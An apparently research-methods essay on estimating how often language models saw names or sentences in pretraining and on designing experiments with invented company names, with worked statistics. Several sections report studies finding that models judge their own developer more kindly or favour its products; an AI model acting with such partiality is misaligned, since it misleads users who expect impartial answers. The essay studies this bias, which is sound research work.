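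Page views are free and easy to look up. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested how well page views reflect training text by searching all 7.4 trillion tokens of that text for the names of people, places, organizations, works of art and products. They first had GPT-4.1 remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. From 5,000 randomly chosen entities of each type, they kept the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest.

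They also asked two OLMo models to rate each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and to choose the more popular of two entities, then turned the choices into a ranking. The table shows how each measure correlated with the counts, averaged over the five types. The ratings and choices are from the larger model, OLMo-3.1-32B.

| Measure | All entities | Lowest 200 of each type | Highest 200 of each type |
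|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Model's ratings | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Model's choices between pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the counts correspond closely to real-world popularity. But the correlations in the first column are high largely because only entities from the two extremes were included. A measure that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random would still have a rank correlation of about 0.75. Within the groups, the correlations for page views were much lower, and among rare people and places they were close to zero (0.003 and −0.022). Some decline is inevitable because the counts within each group cover a narrower range.

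The model's choices did better than page views in every column, so they may be useful when no count is available. But a correlation of 0.3 is too weak to rank rare names reliably. The prompts also asked about popularity rather than familiarity, and a model could learn from a single sentence that a singer is world-famous. And because the ratings come from the model under test, a quirk of that model could affect both its ratings and its answers in the experiment.

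### When a common name becomes the answer

A name that appears often in pretraining text can affect a model's answers even if the model has learned no relevant facts about it. Chan and colleagues studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. "France" appears 211.5 million times in OLMo-2's pretraining text and "Brazil" 67.3 million times, so a model that picks the more common name gets this question wrong.

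Researchers trained small models from scratch and saved copies during training. For each copy, they counted how often each country had appeared in the training text so far, under any of its names, and used a regression to find what best predicted the model's choices. Early on, the models tended to choose the more frequent country. Later they chose by position, always favouring the first or the last country mentioned. When practice examples made up 0.1% of the training text, the models eventually learned the right answers, but with 0.01% they kept choosing by position.

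The frequency phase became much weaker when the researchers selected natural text in which countries appeared about equally often. This suggests that differences in how often countries appeared caused the early preference, although the selected text may also have differed in other ways.

The OLMo-2 models went through the phases in largely the same order, but only those with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to compare countries by area. In the earliest saved copy of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually the wrong answer.

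The effect of a name's footprint therefore depends on how far training has progressed. A footprint can also help a model answer correctly without knowing the fact being tested. Larger countries tend to appear more often in text (the correlation between area and mentions is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model can often pick the larger country by choosing the more familiar name. Renaming the countries prevents the model from using either this shortcut or any knowledge of their areas, so a lower score doesn't prove that it knew the areas.

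### The same sentences in two corpora

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) examined whether a model's loss on a sentence reveals how many copies of that sentence the model has read. If so, researchers could estimate exposure without access to the training text. The study used exact-match counts from two corpora: OLMo-mix, the main pretraining text of the OLMo-2 models, and the Pile, the pretraining text of the Pythia models.

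The main set had 747 sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six novels. Their counts in OLMo-mix and the Pile had a rank correlation of only 0.15. For example, a sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo-mix and 10 times in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 and 14 times.

This disagreement was useful, because it meant that one family of models had read a sentence more often than the other. Some sentences are easier to predict than others regardless of exposure, so Nik Khah compared two models on the same sentence:

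loss difference = loss under OLMo-2 − loss under Pythia

count difference = log(copies in OLMo-mix + 1) − log(copies in the Pile + 1)

If exposure makes a sentence easier to predict, the loss difference should fall as the count difference rises. One family of models might predict Melville's style better in general, so the analysis compared each sentence only with others from the same book. The rank correlation was −0.084 for models with about 7 billion parameters (*p* = 0.016) and −0.065 for those with about 13 billion (*p* = 0.067). Correlations this small mean that exposure accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

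Comparing whole books instead of the sentences within them gave correlations of −0.94 for the smaller models and −0.49 for the larger ones. With only six books, even the stronger correlation is limited evidence of memorization. Memorization normally increases with model size, so the weaker correlation for the larger models suggests that the two model families differ in how easily they predict each author's style.

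The signal was stronger for twelve famous lines, which had a median of 1,192 copies in OLMo-mix. With OLMo-2 1B, a simple test that treats a sentence as familiar if its loss is low scored 0.83 on the famous lines and 0.60 on the ordinary sentences, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the famous lines were common in both corpora. The ratio between their two counts varied only about sixfold, compared with 27-fold for ordinary sentences, and every famous line was more common in OLMo-mix. Nik Khah therefore couldn't vary exposure to a famous line enough to separate its effect from the other effects of fame. The method works only for sentences with so few copies that exposure has little detectable effect.

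### Why a one-word change is not an equal control

To score this test, Nik Khah also needed sentences that the models hadn't read. Most of these were real sentences with one word changed, such as "house" to "cottage", and they had no exact matches in OLMo-mix. But two of the twelve edited famous lines turned out to be versions that people had written.

The models assigned the original a higher probability than its edited version in 92 to 100% of pairs. The typical gap in loss was about 0.4 nats (natural-log units) per token, which makes each token of the original about 1.5 times as probable on average. This gap mostly reflected word choice rather than memory, because Jane Austen's own word usually fits her sentence better than a substitute does. The gap was the same, within the margin of error, whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times.

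Memory did seem to contribute for the famous lines. Their gap grew from 0.55 nats in the smallest model to 0.93 in the largest, more than for any group of ordinary sentences. Fame alone can't explain the growth, because all the models read the same lines, but twelve lines are too few to be conclusive. The choice of control mattered here too, as the smallest model's test score rose from 0.83 to 0.94 when newly written modern sentences replaced the edited lines.

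A model may find a sentence less probable when the invented name "Metronis" replaces "Vancouver", even if it hasn't memorized the original. "Vancouver" is a common word that fits many sentences about Canada, and "Metronis" isn't especially likely in any sentence.

### Do these results apply to names?

Counts of names probably agree much better across corpora than counts of sentences. Kandpal and colleagues compared their co-occurrence counts for trivia questions in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. The number of copies of *Dracula* in a corpus depends on a few decisions, such as whether to include a library of free e-books, while mentions of Dante and Florence come from many unrelated pages. The trivia counts also covered a much wider range than the sentence counts, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Formatting affects name counts less, because a misplaced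 line break can hide a twelve-word sentence from a search but seldom hides a single name.

However, the same linker produced all of those counts. If it confuses two people called John Smith in one corpus, it will probably confuse them in the others. The high correlations show that the corpora are similar, but not that the counts are right.

The correlation of −0.08 doesn't carry over directly to names either, because it was measured with the loss on literary sentences, and other studies have found a clear relationship between name counts and accuracy on factual questions. The true effect for sentences may also be somewhat stronger, because the counts missed copies with different punctuation and everything in OLMo-2's final stage of training. Thirteen of the sampled sentences had no matches in OLMo-mix, although their books are in it. OLMo-2 1B had a lower median loss on these sentences than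 on the ones with matches (3.64 against 4.23), so a count of zero didn't mean the model had never been trained on them.

The problem with fame probably applies to names. A name that is very common in one corpus is likely to be common in all of them. It also tends to come with more varied wording, more translations and more related facts, so comparing existing corpora can't easily show which of these helps the model.

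### Models with private training text

Researchers who study a closed model have to count mentions in text other than its training data. Kandpal and colleagues estimated GPT-3's exposure by counting in OpenWebText, a much smaller public corpus, and scaling up the counts. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used frequencies in internet text to predict where GPT-4 would fail. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times as common online as one that shifts by 12, and in their example GPT-4 decoded only the first correctly. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) takes its counts from Dolma and calls them a "declared proxy". It also acknowledges that the counts don't separate ordinary uses of a word from mentions of the concept it names.

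A count in a public corpus can differ from a closed model's exposure, partly because nobody outside the company knows the mixture of sources. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) therefore calculates exposure under six possible mixtures of languages, code and other text, and reports the spread. The developers of Qwen3.8 also haven't disclosed how much text they trained it on, so the study gives its main results per trillion tokens.

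Developers also filter what they collect. They may remove duplicates, which could reduce the Buffalo shop's 200 addresses to one, or discard pages that seem poorly written. They may also train on some text more than once. *LMEnt* includes models trained for up to six passes over the same corpus, so a name with 50 mentions could have appeared up to 300 times in training. If a developer repeats only certain sources, such as encyclopedias, the ranking of names by frequency can change too.

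Later training stages add more text. Nishida and colleagues had counts for only the first stage, so they tested copies of the OLMo 2 models from before the second. Some of the later text may come from other models, so a count in ordinary web pages would miss many occurrences of a name that models often use, such as "Elara".

If a model's weights are public, researchers can try to estimate exposure from the model itself. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) trains a program on one model's internal representations to predict how often a term occurred in the pretraining data, then applies it to another model without using that model's counts. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* examines the weights of individual tokens. Qwen's vocabulary contains 243 entries that the tokenizer can never produce from text, so they show what a token with no exposure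 looks like. But most names consist of several tokens, all of which can appear in a model's training data even if the name does not.

*Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds that a system trained to report a model's exposure to a string may estimate how common similar strings usually are, rather than how often this particular string appeared in the model's training data. It could report substantial exposure to "rospital" just because the word looks like "hospital".

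### How errors in the estimate bias a comparison

Researchers can add an estimate of how much a model has read about each name to a regression, to test whether real names still have an advantage after adjusting for familiarity. Errors in the estimate will usually make the regression adjust by the wrong amount.

Suppose researchers measure a name's footprint as log₁₀(mentions + 1), and a model's score rises by 10 points for each one-unit increase in footprint. Invented names have a footprint of 0. If the real names average 4, which corresponds to about 10,000 mentions, they will score 40 points higher on average because of familiarity alone.

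Now suppose the researchers' counts contain random errors. On the same logarithmic scale, the reliability of the counts among the real names is

reliability = variance of true footprints / (variance of true footprints + variance of errors)

The regression multiplies the true slope by this number. Some names have high counts only because of errors, and the model does no better on them than their true footprints allow, so the relationship looks flatter than it is. With a reliability of 0.6, the estimated slope is 6 points instead of 10. The regression attributes 6 × 4 = 24 points to familiarity and leaves 16 unexplained:

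unexplained gap = true slope × (1 − reliability) × difference in average footprint = 10 × 0.4 × 4 = 16

The researchers might conclude that strange tokens make invented names harder, even though familiarity explains the whole gap. Adding more names of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

Many counting errors are systematic. If shared names inflate the real names' counts tenfold, their average rises to 5, the regression subtracts 30 points and the unexplained gap is 10. If missed aliases and pronouns make the counts ten times too low, the average falls to 3 and the gap is 22. If the invented names' footprints really are zero, their counts have no such errors to cancel out those in the real names' counts.

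Random errors in the model's scores, by contrast, weaken correlations but leave the slope right on average. Nik Khah raises the possibility that such noise hid that exposure has a larger effect in larger models, because the 13-billion-parameter models ran at reduced numerical precision to fit on one graphics card.

Errors in estimating a name's footprint can also make another explanation look stronger. Chan and colleagues used a regression to separate the models' preference for frequently mentioned countries from their knowledge of the countries' areas, although larger countries also tend to be mentioned more often. They could count mentions in the models' own training text. If they had used a rough count from another corpus, the regression would probably have attributed some of the effect of frequency to area, and the models would have seemed to know more geography than they did.

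## How should an experiment with invented stimuli be designed and analysed?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model judges its own developer more kindly than other companies. If the model judges a rival more harshly, the reason may be that the rival behaved worse.

Finke and Casper (2026) tested this in *Corporate Loyalty* with 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They had 21 models, three from each company, discuss the stories in response to 25 prompts, such as whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was, from 1 to 5.

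Some stories are more damaging than others, and some models are more forgiving. The analysis allows for both. For xAI, for example, it estimates roughly

partiality = (xAI models' score on xAI stories − their score on other stories) − (other models' score on xAI stories − their score on other stories)

If the xAI stories were just milder, every company's models would score higher on them, and the difference would cancel out. On a scale from −1 to 1, partiality was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. The xAI figure equals about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Finke and Casper found no significant partiality for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

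A study of whether models favor their own developer's products needs models from other developers as a control, because every model may choose those products often. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) compared how often models chose their own developer's services in coding tasks with how often unaffiliated models chose them. The difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro was −4.5 percentage points when it wrote code directly and +16.3 when it worked as an agent.

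### What would invented companies add?

*Corporate Loyalty* includes no invented companies, and its main claim can be tested without them. Other real companies are a better comparison because they also appear in the models' training data.

Invented companies could help show whether a partiality of 0.148 means that xAI's models are lenient towards xAI, harsh towards its rivals, or both. An invented company developed none of the models and is not an established rival of any developer, so it provides a reference point. If xAI's models and the others treat invented companies alike but differ on xAI, the partiality is at least partly leniency towards xAI.

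*Value Leakage* (2026) uses a different reference point, comparing models' answers to a post that tags their own developer, another company or no company. Leaving out the name is simpler, but it changes the text and lets the model guess which company the post is about.

Comparing a model's developer directly with an invented company would be a mistake, because a difference could have causes other than loyalty. If Claude defended Anthropic more often than the invented Orrenhaus Labs, it might do the same for any company it had read about. Its answers might also depend on whether it believed the story. In a keyword search by Finke and Casper, Anthropic's models appeared to suspect fabrication in 22% of their answers about Anthropic stories and 9% of those about other companies. A story about an unknown company could raise suspicion for a different reason.

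Swapping the names in real news stories wouldn't work well either. One story is about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering a question. If an invented company replaced xAI, the story would either still identify xAI or stop making sense. The researchers would have to write new stories that could be about any AI company, and use them with both real and invented names.

Experiments with invented companies could show whether a model favours a company just because it has been told that the company made it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models that they were either ChatGPT or Gemini and had them judge job candidates and technologies aligned with one or the other. In all 12 versions of the test, Gemini judged its own side more favourably when told its real identity. But models learn associations with both names in pretraining. If a model favours an invented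 developer, it can't have learned to do so from text about that company. Such experiments still couldn't show whether a developer had made its model partial on purpose.

### Difference-in-differences

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers write stories about data leaks and fill in invented company names. The model discusses each story twice, once with a system prompt that names no developer and once with a prompt that names one of the invented companies, chosen at random, as its developer. A judge decides whether each answer defends the company in the story.

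| Company in the story | No developer named: answers defending it (%) | Developer named: answers defending it (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one named as developer | 30 | 44 | 14 |
| Another invented company | 31 | 36 | 5 |

The difference-in-differences is the change under treatment for one group of names minus the change for the other, here 14 − 5 = 9 percentage points. The model also became more favourable to companies that hadn't "made" it, perhaps because any mention of a corporate developer makes it more cautious. Without the second row, the researchers would have attributed all 14 points to loyalty.

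A missing control can reverse a conclusion. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested whether a biased remark from a user makes a model's own decisions more biased. Llama-3.1-8B's bias score was 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.436 after a neutral message and 0.401 after a biased one. Having any earlier message raised the score by 0.086, and the biased content lowered it by 0.035. Without the neutral condition, the biased remark would have seemed to make the model more biased.

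Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the effect under study. Weerasekara and colleagues call this assumption "satisfied by construction" because their conditions share the same scenario. That is a strong claim, because they used only one neutral message per scenario, so any quirk in it affects all nine comparisons with biased messages. In the loyalty experiment, choosing the developer at random makes the assumption reasonable on average across many names.

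Experimenters can't randomly assign companies to be real or invented, so comparing changes between the two groups is riskier than comparing changes between randomly assigned groups. For example, further training can cause reality drift, which affects real and invented companies differently.

Floor and ceiling effects can make the method misleading even when the assumption seems plausible. Suppose the researchers also name the model's real developer in the prompt. The share of answers defending the real developer rises from 80% to 90%, while the share defending an invented developer rises from 40% to 60%. The difference-in-differences is 10 − 20 = −10 points, as if the prompt had less effect for the real developer. But the share defending the real developer started at 80%, so it could rise by at most 20 points.

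In terms of odds, the two changes are equal. The odds that the model defends its real developer go from 80:20 to 90:10, or from 4 to 9. For the invented developer they go from 40:60 to 60:40, or from about 0.67 to 1.5. Both have been multiplied by 2.25. The researchers can therefore say that both shares rose, but which rose more depends on the scale. (The model may also have known its real developer already, in which case the prompt told it nothing new.)

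Comparing odds doesn't help when scores start at 0% or 100%. A model that always defends its developer can't show any increase, while a model that never defends an invented company may have become more sympathetic without yet changing an answer. Researchers can reduce the problem by running a pilot to find stories with middling scores for both groups, or by using a finer measure than yes or no. The problem hardly arises in the table above, where the two groups start at 30% and 31%.

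### Why one name isn't enough

A researcher could ask a model about one invented company, such as Orrenhaus Labs, 10,000 times and measure very precisely how it responds to that name, but the result wouldn't support a claim about invented companies in general. Generalising from the one name would be an example of what Herbert Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

Clark illustrated it with a thought experiment by Coleman, which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) applies to language models. Suppose people do equally well on nouns and verbs in some task. One researcher picks a few of each at random, tests many people and finds that nouns are significantly easier. Another picks different words and finds that verbs are significantly easier. Both results hold for the words tested, and testing more people on the same words would only make both researchers more confident.

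Ball and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked GPT-4 to count how often one of two words appeared in a list. With lists of 20 items, it was right 48.2% of the time for "mango" and "peach" but 29.6% for "airedale" and "aspidistra". Each figure comes from 500 trials, with a conventional margin of error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain the gap. With lists of 10 items, the choice of words made no significant difference. GPT-4 is an old model, but a researcher who tested it only on fruit would have missed the effect of word choice.

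Psychologists have made the same mistake when their stimuli were people. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), discuss studies of whether jurors believe child witnesses less than adults. The studies had conflicting results, and most had used one child and one adult. When Wells and two colleagues used 14 witnesses in each of three age groups, credibility varied far more within the groups than between them. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

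Using a single stimulus is less of a problem when it appears in every condition. If the model judges Orrenhaus Labs with and without a prompt naming it as the model's developer, the name can't explain the difference between the two sets of judgements. The result may still not hold for other names.

### A model with random effects for names

The usual remedy is to treat the names as a random sample from all those the researcher might have used. For answer *i* about name *j*,

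score = *μ* + *βx*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *μ* is the baseline, *x*ⱼ is 1 for names in the group of interest and 0 for the others, and *β* is the difference between the groups. The random effect *u*ⱼ is how far a particular name lies from its group's average, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the remaining variation from one answer to the next. If *u* has standard deviation *τ* and *e* has standard deviation *σ*, the average for a group of *J* names with *K* answers each has

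standard error = √(*τ*² / *J* + *σ*² / *JK*)

Collecting more answers per name shrinks only the second term. Suppose names differ by *τ* = 10 points and *σ* = 50 points, which is about right for yes-or-no answers that split evenly.

| | 2 names, 100 answers each | 40 names, 5 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Total answers | 200 | 200 |
| Variance due to names | 10² / 2 = 50 | 10² / 40 = 2.5 |
| Variance due to answers | 50² / 200 = 12.5 | 50² / 200 = 12.5 |
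| Standard error (points) | 7.9 | 3.9 |

With the same number of answers, an estimate is twice as precise with 40 names as with two. With two names, even a million answers each would leave a standard error of 7.1. An analysis that ignored variation between names would give a standard error of 3.5 for both designs, which is nearly right for 40 names but far too low for two. In simulations of experiments with words, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that tests which ignore one source of variation can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as they should.

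In a difference-in-differences analysis, a name's usual score cancels out because the same name appears before and after the treatment. But some names may respond more to the treatment than others. The statistical model then needs a second random effect, *v*ⱼ, for how much name *j*'s change differs from the average change. If several language models judge the same names and the researcher wants to generalize beyond those models, they need random effects too. *DEPART* (2026) uses random effects for combinations of models, benchmarks and languages, partly because estimating hundreds of separate fixed effects would be unstable.

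These choices can change a published conclusion. GSM-Symbolic, a well-known test, contains 50 versions of each of 100 school maths problems, with new names and numbers. The paper that introduced it reported lower scores on the new versions across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of those models, included a random effect for each original problem in the analysis, and found a significant change in only eight.

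The other 12 models may also have been affected, since 100 problems could be too few to reveal a small drop. Drops in many models are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the models answered versions of the same 100 problems.

### Rotating names and shuffling labels

If Orrenhaus Labs is always the developer and Cultramive always the other company, any difference between them may come from the names, since "Labs", for instance, suggests research. Counterbalancing prevents this by rotating the names, so that each one is the developer in some runs and the other company in others. The researchers should also rotate the stories, so that the worst leak doesn't always happen at the same company. A Latin square is a grid that pairs every name with every story once, which keeps the number of runs small. Finke and Casper used a nested version to spread prompts and judges evenly across their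 comparisons.

Schuurman (2011) summarizes an argument by Raaijmakers and colleagues that careful counterbalancing or matching greatly reduces the bias Clark described, so that a conventional test is enough. This is true for comparing conditions, but rotating two names doesn't show how a model would respond to a third, so a claim about names in general still needs a larger sample.

A permutation test uses the random assignment itself to work out how surprising a result is. Suppose the researchers have eight names and draw four at random to serve as developers, while the other four appear only as other companies:

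1. They calculate the change for each name and then the difference-in-differences.
2. They list every way of choosing four developers from the eight names. There are 70.
3. They recalculate the difference-in-differences for each choice, leaving the names' changes as they were.
4. The *p*-value is the share of the 70 results that are at least as large as the real one.

If the real assignment gives the largest result, *p* is 1/70, or about 0.014. With only two names, there are two possible assignments, so *p* cannot be below 0.5, however many answers the researchers collect. If every name was used in both roles, the researchers instead swap the two roles at random within each name.

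Researchers should shuffle whole names, because shuffling individual answers would repeat Clark's fallacy by treating 100 answers about one name as 100 independent pieces of evidence.

Finke and Casper also used a different kind of permutation test. They fitted their model without partiality, shuffled the leftover errors among answers with the same prompt, judge company and developer, and estimated partiality again. They did this a million times. The analysis treats the stories as fixed, so its *p*-values concern these 206 stories. They defend this on the grounds that their thorough search for negative coverage found nearly all the available stories. The defence is weaker for future stories, especially about DeepSeek, because the sample included only about 15 stories about that company. It doesn't work for invented names, because researchers can always invent more.

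### Matching and excluding names

Rotation can't remove the differences between real and invented names, so researchers who compare the two groups have to match them as closely as possible. They should measure the length of each name in tokens, using the tokenizer of the model they are testing, and match the whole range of lengths as well as the average. They should also match the type of entity that the names suggest. For example, the invented name Cultramive was used for a bicycle company in an earlier experiment, and a model might not treat it as an AI company unless the researchers call it "Cultramive AI". If they add that clue, the real names need a similar one.

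It is safer to measure whether new stimuli match the originals than to assume that they do. GSM-Symbolic states that the range of numbers in its new problems had not increased significantly. Długosz and colleagues compared the new problems with the originals and found that the new numbers were systematically larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. After they adjusted for this, the change in scores was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

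Researchers need to decide beforehand what makes a name unsuitable. They might exclude any name that occurs in an open training corpus, that the tokenizer splits into more than six pieces, or that the model links to a real company in a pilot. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* warns that freedom to choose items can lead to false positives. For example, a researcher who has seen the score for "Orrenhaus Labs" could easily justify dropping it because it sounds German.

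Preregistration, or publishing the plan before collecting the data, makes such decisions visible. Finke and Casper preregistered their study and later listed the plan's errors. For example, two of the 25 scoring guides ran in the wrong direction, and the plan was inconsistent about whether the test was one-sided. They corrected the scores and reported the more conservative two-sided test. They had also dropped 19 of 225 stories because they couldn't get the full text, a reason unrelated to the models' answers.

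### Which controls does each claim need?

| Claim | Control groups |
|---|---|
| The model judges its developer more kindly than it judges other companies | Other real companies, and models from other developers judging the same stories |
| It is lenient towards its developer, not just harsh towards rivals | The same, plus invented companies in matched stories, judged by all the models |
| Telling a model who made it is enough to make it favour that company | Invented companies chosen at random as developer and others not chosen, each with and without the prompt |
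| Training on documents about a company made the model kinder to it | The model before training, invented companies absent from the documents, and a copy trained on unrelated documents |
| Familiarity explains why the model treats real companies differently from invented ones | Real companies from obscure to famous, with estimates of their footprints and of the error in those estimates |
| The effect holds for invented names in general | Many names made by the same method, rotated across conditions and treated as random effects |
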